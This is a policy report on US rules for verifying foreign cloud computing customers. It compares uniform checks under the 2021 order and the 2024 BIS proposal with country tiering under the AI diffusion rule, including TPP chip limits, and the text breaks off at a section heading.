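# Scaling cloud customer verification by the risk of the customer's country

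## How cloud customers are checked, and what "the customer's country" can mean

Customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means establishing who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before or while serving it. Banks developed the practice, and since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend it to cloud computing, the renting of computers over a network, particularly for foreign customers. A government that wants this must also decide whether providers should check all foreign customers equally or check those from some countries more strictly. The answer depends on what a cloud provider can find out about its customers, and on which of several places counts as a customer's country.

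### What the provider rents out and what it knows

This report concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing power, storage or networks on a provider's machines. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which told the Commerce Department to write verification rules, defines IaaS by customers' ability to run software they choose. The customer controls the operating system and applications, while the provider manages most of the hardware. The definition covers part of a shared server, a whole machine reserved for one customer, and free trials.

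The most advanced AI models need data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips. Building one costs so much upfront that developers often rent chips from cloud providers instead. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to work out what information those providers hold on their customers. Providers hold legal names, email addresses, phone numbers, identity documents, card and bank details, tax identifiers, and the internet (IP) addresses, devices and language settings customers use to log in. They collect this information to send bills, sell further services and catch fraud.

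A customer can fake much of this, but it can hardly fake the billing records of which machines it rented and for how many hours. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and Heim and colleagues think these readings would usually be enough to tell a very large training run from other work. Providers normally don't see the customer's code or data.

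So a provider tends to know quite well how much a customer uses but rather poorly who the customer is. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what providers collect before they open an account. Industry commenters replied that there is no uniform set of information, though providers normally want an email address and a means of payment. Their replies are summarized in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In 2023 American providers still had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips, according to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

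The provider would first check the name on the account against documents. Finding out who owns the customer is harder, because a credit card shows neither its beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it) nor its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership or control). For riskier clients, banks use enhanced due diligence, which can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide its identity. They think this is feasible because so few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

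Verification also creates records that investigators could use months after an attack. Under the 2021 order, providers would have to keep each customer's name, national identification number, address, source of payment, and contact details, along with the IP address and time of each login. A provider can also refuse or cut off a customer if it dislikes what it finds, which needs no new technology because the provider controls the machines. Egan and Heim emphasize this ability, since a provider can end rented access at any time but nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

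### Why foreign customers

The older worry is hacking. In the 2021 order, President Trump described foreign attackers who rent American servers, carry out attacks, then move to other servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain it through legal process. Foreign resellers, who rent from an American provider and resell the service, make these attackers even harder to trace. Trump signed the order on his last full day in office. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) linked it to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected SolarWinds's software and targeted government agencies, among others.

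A newer concern is AI. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it targeted purchases made through companies abroad. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have since November 2023 needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US export-control list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. This applies even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere. But a company that isn't allowed to buy chips might still rent them through remote access, which means using chips in a data center over a network without taking possession of them. In 2023 Egan and Heim found that Chinese companies could do this with no formal oversight. That October, President Biden added a related concern when he ordered that providers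 report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

These worries call for different checks. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon and will probably give a false name, so a check aimed at hackers has to cover small accounts and rely on login records. A company training an advanced model needs a great many chips for a long time. It may well give its real name, and in that case the check has to establish who owns the company and how much computing power it is getting. Commerce wrote its 2024 customer-identification proposal with both in mind.

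"How much" requires a unit. US export controls use total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip it is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length)

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. If it can perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000, so working faster on shorter, less precise numbers doesn't raise its score. For comparison, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it set the ceiling at 21,000 TPP, with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 fell below both.

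TPP can be added up across chips, so 750 of the 16,000-point chips reach 12 million, the threshold in the remote access rule, a US export control of November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the count can include chips in several data centers if the centers are linked to work as one. But TPP measures only the size of the machine, not how long it is used. Renting those 750 chips for a year instead of a day allows 365 times as much computing at the same TPP. Egan and Heim would instead set their verification threshold in total operations, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours on its bills.

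### Three places that all get called the customer's country

Suppose a company whose ultimate parent is in China rents chips in a data center in Norway, and its engineers log in from Canada.

Traditional export controls depend on where the goods are sent. The chips went to Norway, so Norway is the country that matters, and the provider knows this for certain because it runs the building. Other powers depend on where the customer is. The 2021 order lets the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts held by foreign persons located in a particular country, which is Canada if location means where the users are. The provider's main evidence of their location is the IP address, which a determined customer can disguise. The 2023 restriction on chip purchases depends on who controls the company, so the company counts as Chinese wherever its staff and rented machines are. Logins and invoices don't reliably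 show who controls a company, so the provider has to ask and then verify the answer.

Officials sometimes use more than one of these meanings in the same sentence. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires license applicants to list remote users that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The company in the example goes on the list because of its parent, and a wholly Canadian company working from an office in Shanghai would seem to go on it because of its location. A reviewer might have quite different reasons to worry about these two customers.

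Whether a customer counts as foreign also depends on the definition. Under the Trump administration's order, a US person includes any entity organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. If the Chinese parent sets up a Delaware subsidiary and rents through it, the subsidiary is not a foreign customer under the order, though it would still count as Chinese under a test based on the ultimate parent.

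### Coverage, depth and restriction

"Treating countries differently" can also mean three things. A government can vary coverage, meaning which customers a provider must check. It can vary the depth of the check, from looking at a passport to investigating shareholders. Or it can vary the restriction, meaning what the provider must refuse, or may supply only under license, after the check. Any of these can differ by country while the others stay the same for everyone.

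The 2021 order's identity check covers every foreign person who opens an account, whatever their country. A separate section lets the Commerce Secretary ban accounts from a given country, or attach conditions to them, if a significant number of people there use American cloud services for attacks or resell them to attackers. In judging a country, the Secretary must consider, among other things, how far it is a source of attacks and whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments obtain evidence for each other.

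Providers can vary how thoroughly they check customers without considering country. Some respondents to the Commerce Department's questions in 2021 asked for freedom to adjust their checks to risk. Heim and colleagues propose that providers spot-check less risky activity and monitor riskier activity continuously. Their suggested reasons for a closer look include the amount of computing power, a record of breaking rules, and a place on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties that face extra license requirements.

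However, the three settings are not fully independent. A provider can't know that a customer has no Chinese parent until it has looked into the customer's ownership, so a restriction on companies from a handful of countries may require it to question every customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote access rule, requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out robust due diligence on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A short list of countries therefore saves less work than one might expect, and most of the saving comes after the first round of questions, when the provider can leave cleared customers alone.

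That rule and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, are export controls that set license requirements for moving chips. They affect cloud customers indirectly, because whoever supplies or runs a data center has to know whom it will serve. The 2024 proposal would instead have required cloud providers to identify their customers.

### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008, someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export-control rules, applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider was also not the exporter of any results the user took away. Since the service lay outside the regulations, the provider had no duty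 to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS kept some exceptions. An American provider needed a license if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The missile requirement depended on where the work took place, so a national of a listed country working elsewhere did not trigger it.

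The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server, sends it data and gets results back has not received the program, so no software has been exported. The opinion concerned applications, not chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that each letter addressed particular facts and neither was meant to set general rules for the cloud.

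This reasoning did little harm to export controls while the computers were ordinary, but after 2022 it left an obvious gap. A Chinese company could not receive the most advanced chips, but it could generally still use them remotely in the United States or any other country where they could be exported without a license. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access itself. As of March the bill was in a Senate committee. BIS acted in November without that authority, by attaching conditions to the chips that go into data centers. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), considers this a substantial narrowing of the old position but not a complete reversal.

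American policy has so far taken three approaches to the customer's country. Uniform treatment, the approach of the 2024 customer-identification proposal, applies the same verification duties to all foreign customers. Country tiering, the approach of the AI diffusion rule, places every country in a group and sets a customer's checks or limits by that group. The remote access rule takes a narrower approach, in which the government names a few countries of concern and reserves its heaviest restrictions for companies belonging to them.

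## The case for checking every foreign customer alike

The main American attempt to treat foreign customers alike is the 2024 customer-identification proposal, which would apply the same rules to a bank in London and a start-up in Shenzhen. Commerce based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers and did not make it an export control under the Export Administration Regulations, so it could regulate the renting of computers directly.

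### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

Trump's order of January 19, 2021 was about hackers. His national security adviser said it closed a longstanding loophole in rented American infrastructure (O'Brien, 2021, *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*). That September the Commerce Department asked the public how to carry out the order. It received 21 comments and published a draft rule more than two years later.

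Biden's order of October 30, 2023 added reports on foreign customers' AI training and told Commerce to make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a single proposal to carry out both orders on January 29, 2024 and took comments until April 29. It received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*.

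Commerce has not finalized the rule. As of April 2026, the last event in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* was the close of comments two years earlier.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order. No provider's duties changed, because none had taken effect. But Commerce lost that order's instruction to require the AI training reports and the reseller checks. The 2021 order doesn't clearly authorize the AI reports, because it concerns cyberattacks. It may authorize the reseller checks, since it already calls for procedures to verify foreigners who sub-lease a provider's machines. The rest of the proposal came from the 2021 order, which Trump left in place. The proposal would again be mostly a measure against hackers if Commerce revived it now.

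### What a provider would have to do

A provider would first have to decide whether the customer is foreign. An account falls outside the rule only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, and Commerce counts as a beneficial owner anyone who has substantial control of the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. The rule would therefore probably cover a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary because of its owners, even though the subsidiary is American under the 2021 order's definitions. The provider would also have to use reasonable diligence to find out whether a customer is American, rather than simply take its word.

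Next the provider would collect the identity, payment, contact and login details that the 2021 order calls for, along with the places where the customer will use the service. A company would also give the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners. Commerce dropped national identification numbers from the order's list after public comments convinced it that checking them was unduly burdensome and unnecessary. BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, thinks the places of use should be dropped too, because a single customer may log in from dozens of locations at once and a provider can't reasonably list them.

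The provider would then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Its written program would have to explain what it does when it can't form that belief, including when it refuses an account, allows limited use while it keeps checking, or closes the account. It would also have to offer some redress to honest customers who fail the check.

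The provider would keep the data, a copy or description of any documents, and a note of how it resolved discrepancies. Only employees who needed the records for their work could see them. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck its information from time to time.

The American provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller had its own identification program that met the same minimum standards. If the provider had evidence that a reseller wasn't running its program, or wasn't making a good-faith effort to prevent attacks, it would have to act, and eventually drop the reseller.

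Providers would certify all this to Commerce every year. On the form, they would report how they verify identities and detect attacks, how many customers they have, who their resellers are, and how many foreign accounts remain unverified. A new provider would have to file the form before serving its first foreign customer.

The last duty was to report to Commerce when a provider knew that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft and any relevant security incidents from the past four years. Commerce planned to set the technical threshold for such models later, in separate rules.

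This duty covered more than ordinary rentals. An American cloud company might invest in a foreign AI developer and provide part of the money as computing credits. It would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train a model above the threshold.

| Duty | Deadline in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Start complying | Expected within one year of the final rule |
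| Verify a foreign customer | Before opening the account, though a program could allow limited use during the check |
| Keep records | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Give Commerce a written program on request | 10 calendar days |
| End the relationship with a reseller that has not fixed its failings | 30 calendar days |
| Report a large training run | 15 calendar days, or 30 if it took place through a foreign reseller |
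| Correct a training report or answer follow-up questions | 15 calendar days |

A violation could cost a provider $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators faced up to 20 years in prison.

### The same coverage, but different depth

Each provider would design what Commerce called a "risk-based" program, suited to its size, its services, the ways people open accounts, the identifying information available to it and its customer base. A company renting out small web servers and one renting out thousands of AI chips could check their customers quite differently, and Commerce could demand changes to a program that didn't suit the provider's risks. Country is not on the list of risk factors, though a provider could presumably consider it when assessing its customer base.

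Commerce would exempt a provider from the identity checks, though not from the AI training reports, if it ran a good enough program for detecting and stopping abuse. It would also consider whether the provider shared data with others in a consortium and helped police with investigations. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology sees potential in this exemption if Commerce specifies the minimum contents of such a program, allows time to build one and follows due process before revoking an exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association for hosting companies and data centers, argues in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that qualifying would probably take more work than the checks themselves.

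The government could still treat countries differently through the 2021 order's "special measures", which are bans or conditions on accounts. One kind applies to particular foreign persons who have a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of offering services that attackers use. The other kind, described earlier, applies to a whole country. To impose it, the Commerce Secretary needs reasonable grounds to conclude that the jurisdiction has a significant number of foreign persons who do either of these things.

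The Secretary would consider the jurisdiction's record as a source of attacks, any legal assistance treaty, evidence that attackers had obtained American services from sellers there, and American investigators' experience of getting information from it. The Secretary would also consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business in the jurisdiction. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce published a finding that it was still necessary. The starting date is unclear because measures take effect 30 days after publication according to the preamble, but the rule itself gives providers at least 180 days.

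These tests concern what people in a jurisdiction do with American servers. The listed factors don't include whether its government is an ally or a rival. Training a large AI model isn't a ground for a special measure, so a country could host many such projects without qualifying for one. Because the measure depends on location, a ban on accounts from China wouldn't by itself cover a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

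The phrase "significant number" is the weak point because Commerce did not define it. If it means a raw count, it would cover large countries before small ones, no matter how well the large countries policed their own networks. But the definition of a jurisdiction allows some precision because it includes regions and territories within a country.

### Why treat all countries alike

A uniform rule lets a government find out who its cloud customers are before deciding which of them to worry about. This matters because attackers choose where they appear to come from. According to i2Coalition, a presidential advisory committee of technology and telecommunications executives found in 2023 that most malicious actors route their activity through at least one intermediary. If customers from Portugal got a lighter check than customers from Brazil, a hacker would try to appear Portuguese, whereas a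 uniform check would give no advantage to appearing to come from one country over another.

Commerce reasoned similarly when it refused to exempt small providers, arguing that even a small company with unregulated access could let attackers reach the wider network. A group of exempt countries would raise the same problem.

A customer could still get around the rule by posing as American or by renting from a foreign provider. Renting from a foreign provider would sometimes be easy, because Commerce excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers from the rule. Uniform treatment removes only the advantage of choosing one foreign country over another when renting from an American company.

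Checking every foreign customer alike also keeps risks in friendly countries visible. An attacker who rents a server through a French company leaves the same records as one who rents it through a Russian company, and the police may need them just as much. The difference would have been larger for AI. If a developer in a friendly country trained a very powerful model on American machines but protected it badly, a foreign intelligence service could steal it. A rule aimed only at hostile countries might never bring the project to Washington's attention. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have reported the training run and described the developer's security. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order has weakened this part of the case, because without those reports uniform checks would mostly produce records that the provider keeps until investigators ask for them.

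Uniform checks are also easier diplomatically, because no official has to explain to a friendly government why its companies face a harder check than its neighbor's. If the Secretary does single out a jurisdiction, he or she must give the grounds in a written determination, and the government concerned can dispute the evidence or try to fix the problem before the year is up. That is easier than contesting a general judgment about how far the US government trusts it.

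### The objections

Commerce never answered the 2024 comments in a final rule. Its replies come from the proposal, where it had already responded to similar complaints from 2021.

Cost was one of them. Commerce estimated that identifying and verifying a customer would take an employee 20 minutes, which comes to about $39. Its low estimate for carrying out these checks was $77,880 a year, and the high one was $71.5 million:

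20 providers × 100 new accounts × $38.94 = $77,880

1,837 providers × 1,000 new accounts × $38.94 ≈ $71.5 million

With the other duties, the total came to between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one because Commerce didn't know how many companies it would be regulating. For the low estimate, it counted 25 core providers and assumed that some already had suitable programs. For the high estimate, it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it admitted that most probably don't sell cloud services. In the high estimate, providers would spend slightly more on updating their written programs ($72.8 million) than on checking customers. Commerce put the government's cost at $409,200, but the figures it gives (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) multiply to just over $1 million.

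i2Coalition considers all of this far too low. It cites a 2022 survey in which global banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is not very close. Most banks in the survey carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month and nearly all had at least 500 employees on the job, so an employee completed eight a month at most. Reviews that slow look like investigations of a client's business, which Commerce would not have required for an ordinary account.

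The coalition's argument about the number of companies is stronger. More than 17,000 American businesses fall into the census category for hosting and data processing, and Commerce said its definition of IaaS included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. Not all of these businesses would be covered, but if they were, and each had 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, the checks would cost $663 million even at Commerce's price. One of the coalition's members also estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. If 200 companies spent that much, their start-up costs alone would exceed the top of Commerce's annual range.

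Part of the cost comes from checking customers who aren't foreign. BSA and i2Coalition argue that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without checking everyone, including Americans. Commerce tried to limit this by having providers collect basic data from all prospective customers but verify only the foreign ones. This helps less than it seems to, because providers must also look into any claim to be American, and a company facing a $250,000 penalty will be cautious. The same objection applies to checking only customers from a short list of countries.

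Other commenters worried about privacy. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of a threat to online free speech and commerce. i2Coalition cited people under repressive governments who depend on private connections and file storage. Nearly all of them would count as foreign, and a provider that couldn't verify them might have to turn them away. BSA added that a store of identity records attracts thieves, and that keeping it for two years could cause trouble with allies whose laws require companies to hold as little data as possible. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. Commerce had chosen two years so that police could still get the records if they later suspected an account. It offered restricted access and encryption as safeguards, which protect the records from outsiders but do little for people who are afraid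 to give their names.

A narrower definition of the service would help more. A person who wants a private connection to read the news doesn't need a rented server, and Commerce could exclude private connection services without losing information about the customers who rent AI chips.

BSA argued that the training reports would also break the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids providers to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It suggested that foreign customers instead report their own training runs above a set amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that providers only check that they had done so. i2Coalition said providers cannot tell whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues think billing and power data would usually reveal a very large run, so the coalition's objection is stronger for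 small models than for the ones Commerce cared about most. BSA also wanted Commerce to handle hacking and AI in separate rules. The revocation of the 2023 order has since largely had that effect.

Both associations predicted that customers would leave for foreign providers, which wouldn't ask for ownership details or make them wait, but neither estimated how many would leave. The delay was open to negotiation, because Commerce had asked whether providers should be able to grant access before they finished checking. The ownership questions are harder to relax, and they would mainly affect the corporate customers that spend the most.

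The most damaging objection is that the checks might not stop attackers. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). i2Coalition notes that the presidential committee had gone further and concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Attackers could buy stolen identities, which would increase demand for them, or move to uncooperative providers abroad. But the committee said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the options, so its conclusion is a judgment by people who know the industry and partly represent it. Commerce also said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

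The objection is quite convincing for hackers. It is less convincing for a company renting thousands of chips, because the company can't use a stolen passport to show where its money comes from. If that is right, the identity check is weakest against hacking, the threat for which Trump ordered it in 2021, and more useful against large-scale chip rental, the threat Biden added.

BSA also proposed a small exception to uniform treatment. It suggested that Commerce exempt lower-risk foreign governments that rent American cloud services. Commerce would then have to decide which governments are lower-risk.

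## The case for ranking all countries in tiers

A year after the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted every country by how far the United States would trust it with advanced AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, was an export control, so it affected cloud customers only through the companies that owned the chips or rented them out.

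BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. Until then, exporters had needed a license for advanced AI chips only for some destinations and buyers. The new rule required a license for every destination, with exceptions that mostly depended on the country. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. The rule is still the fullest American design for country tiering, but it left no record of how tiers work in practice.

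### Which countries went where

The law firm Covington describes the rule's three groups of countries as tiers and lists the countries in the barred tier as of January 2025.

| Tier | Members |
|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom |
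| Middle | Every other country, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates |
| Barred | East and South Asia: China, Macau, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia, Afghanistan. Middle East: Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon. Europe: Russia, Belarus. Africa: Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Americas: Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua, Haiti |

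BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have measures against diversion, which means controlled chips reaching a user or place that the license or rule did not allow. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Outsiders could check the first criterion by looking at a country's export laws and prosecutions, but whether its companies would support those shared interests is more a matter of judgment.

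BIS published no scores or reasons for individual countries, so a government outside the top tier couldn't tell which criterion it had failed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, infers from the top tier's omission of Poland and the Baltic states that a close alliance was not enough to qualify. On this reading, the United States wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement mirrored its own.

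For the barred tier, BIS kept its existing restrictions on Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 instead of applying these criteria. As a result, Haiti and the Central African Republic were in the same tier as China.

A middle-tier government could improve its country's position by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, describes agreements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. In return, BIS could raise the country's chip allowance by up to 100 percent. BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list had no countries on it when BIS published it.

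The rule had no procedure for moving a country from the middle tier to the top. The barred tier, however, followed Country Group D:5, so any country that BIS added to that group would have dropped into it. If either government canceled an assurance agreement, BIS could also withdraw the privileges of trusted data center operators in that country.

### How many chips each country could have

Companies in top-tier countries could buy any number of chips without a license if their headquarters and ultimate parents were also in the top tier. For the middle tier, BIS set limits measured in total processing performance (TPP).

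Any company from outside the barred tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent, so a corporate group couldn't multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, but the White House expected it to cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders.

Larger buyers in the middle tier needed a license, and each application had to include a firm purchase order. BIS would presume in favor of these applications until the licenses for a country added up to 790 million TPP for the whole of 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse them. CSIS's figures put Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, at about 15,830 TPP, which gives:

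790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,830 TPP per chip ≈ 49,900 H100s

A data center operator could avoid the country allowance by becoming a validated end user, which meant that BIS had vetted it in advance and exporters could supply it without a separate license each time. Companies from anywhere outside the barred tier could apply for "national" status, which required a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Only companies from the top tier could get "universal" status, which covered the top and middle tiers with a single approval.

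| Buyer | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any company outside the barred tier, without a license | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary license holders in one middle-tier country | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same country after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| One national validated operator in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
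| One universal validated operator | 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier, and 7 percent in any one country there | Depends on its size |

The 50,000-chip allowance was therefore no ceiling on a country. Three national validated operators could have installed another 960,000 H100s there by 2027.

Universal operators, counting their parents and subsidiaries, had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled computing power in top-tier countries. They could place at most 7 percent in any single country outside that tier, and American operators had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India, so it would have to build in at least four to reach 250,000. Even 70,000 would exceed the ordinary allowance for all of India.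 Because the limits were percentages, they rose with an operator's total computing power, which suited the largest American cloud providers.

CSIS calculates that the 50,000-chip allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,000 GB300s, and describes the caps as shrinking. That is slightly misleading, because by the TPP measure 13,000 GB300s can do as much work as the 50,000 older chips. The allowance does shrink as a share of what the leading developers use. BIS wanted some gap of this kind, and set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

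Even so, if one company owned all 50,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rule's threshold for an advanced model, in about two months. A company with 1,700 would need almost five years. The country allowance alone could not reliably keep advanced training out of the middle tier, and BIS also restricted what many chip owners could do for their customers.

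### How a chip rule reached cloud customers

These restrictions depended on a new control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. The control covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers had not published the weights, except those weaker than the best published model. In this section, "controlled models" are the models it covered.

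A company that bought chips under the top-tier exception had to sign a one-time promise before the first shipment. It agreed that, without permission from BIS, it would not rent out the chips to train a controlled model for a customer whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the top tier. The exporter had to send the promise to BIS if the company was receiving 253 million TPP in all, or about 16,000 H100s.

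A cloud provider in Frankfurt could keep this promise only if it knew who owned each customer with a very large training job. The promise in effect required the provider to verify those customers, without specifying a method.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists more conditions that validated operators had to accept. Unless BIS agreed, they could not train a controlled model outside the top tier, or rent out chips anywhere to train one for a customer headquartered outside that tier. They could fine-tune a controlled model (train a finished model further) if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. They could also rent out chips for inference, the everyday running of a finished model. BIS said it would prohibit that only if it placed the same restriction on computers in the United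 States.

All validated operators had to carry out continuous due diligence on their users and keep the records for five years. They also had to make sure that their chips did not support the military or intelligence services of barred-tier countries, or censorship or unlawful surveillance anywhere. National operators, but not universal ones, had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied and an updated list of current customers every six months.

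An American provider without validated status could buy chips for a data center in Virginia without making any commitments, because it was not exporting them. For such providers, BIS added a "red flag" to the list of warning signs it publishes for exporters. The red flag applied when a provider was helping to train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the top tier. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would send the model's weights abroad without a license. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. If the customer exported the weights illegally, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

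This got around the 2009 advisory opinion by treating the transfer of the finished model to a parent company abroad as an export, even though renting out the computer still was not one. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary, which the 2021 executive order doesn't treat as a foreign customer.

Buyers who used the small-order exception did not have to meet these conditions. They had to promise not to pass the chips to forbidden users, but their declaration had no clause on cloud customers. A small Malaysian company could therefore install 1,700 H100s and rent them to anyone whom other export rules did not exclude.

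### An Indian customer and a Chinese one

Suppose an Indian-owned software company in Bangalore wants to run a chatbot on rented chips. A national validated operator in Mumbai can serve it and will include the company's name in the next report to BIS. The company can also fine-tune an advanced model there within the 25 percent limit.

The company then decides to train its own model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and keep the weights private. The Mumbai operator has to refuse unless BIS gives permission. A provider in Frankfurt has promised to do the same. An American provider without validated status may accept the job, but it should ask what will happen to the weights. Sending them to Bangalore requires a license, and BIS would presume against granting it. The company might do better to buy its own chips under an ordinary license, if India's allowance has not run out and the license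 does not prohibit such training.

Now suppose the customer is a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. It can't use the small-order exception, and BIS would presume that any license to supply it with chips should be denied. But its options for renting chips are close to the Indian company's. A validated data center in Malaysia could rent it chips to run a finished model, or to train one below the threshold, provided the work didn't serve the Chinese military or break another export rule. The White House confirmed that countries of concern would keep access to general-purpose applications, from telecommunications to banking.

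If the Singapore company wanted to train a controlled model, it would get the same refusal as the Indian company in Malaysia or Frankfurt, and the American provider would ask it the same question. Each of these provisions separates the top tier from everyone else. BIS also applied the same presumption against sending weights to companies from the middle and barred tiers. It might have granted more exceptions to Indian companies than to Chinese ones, but the written conditions for cloud customers came close to a two-tier system.

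### Why rank every country

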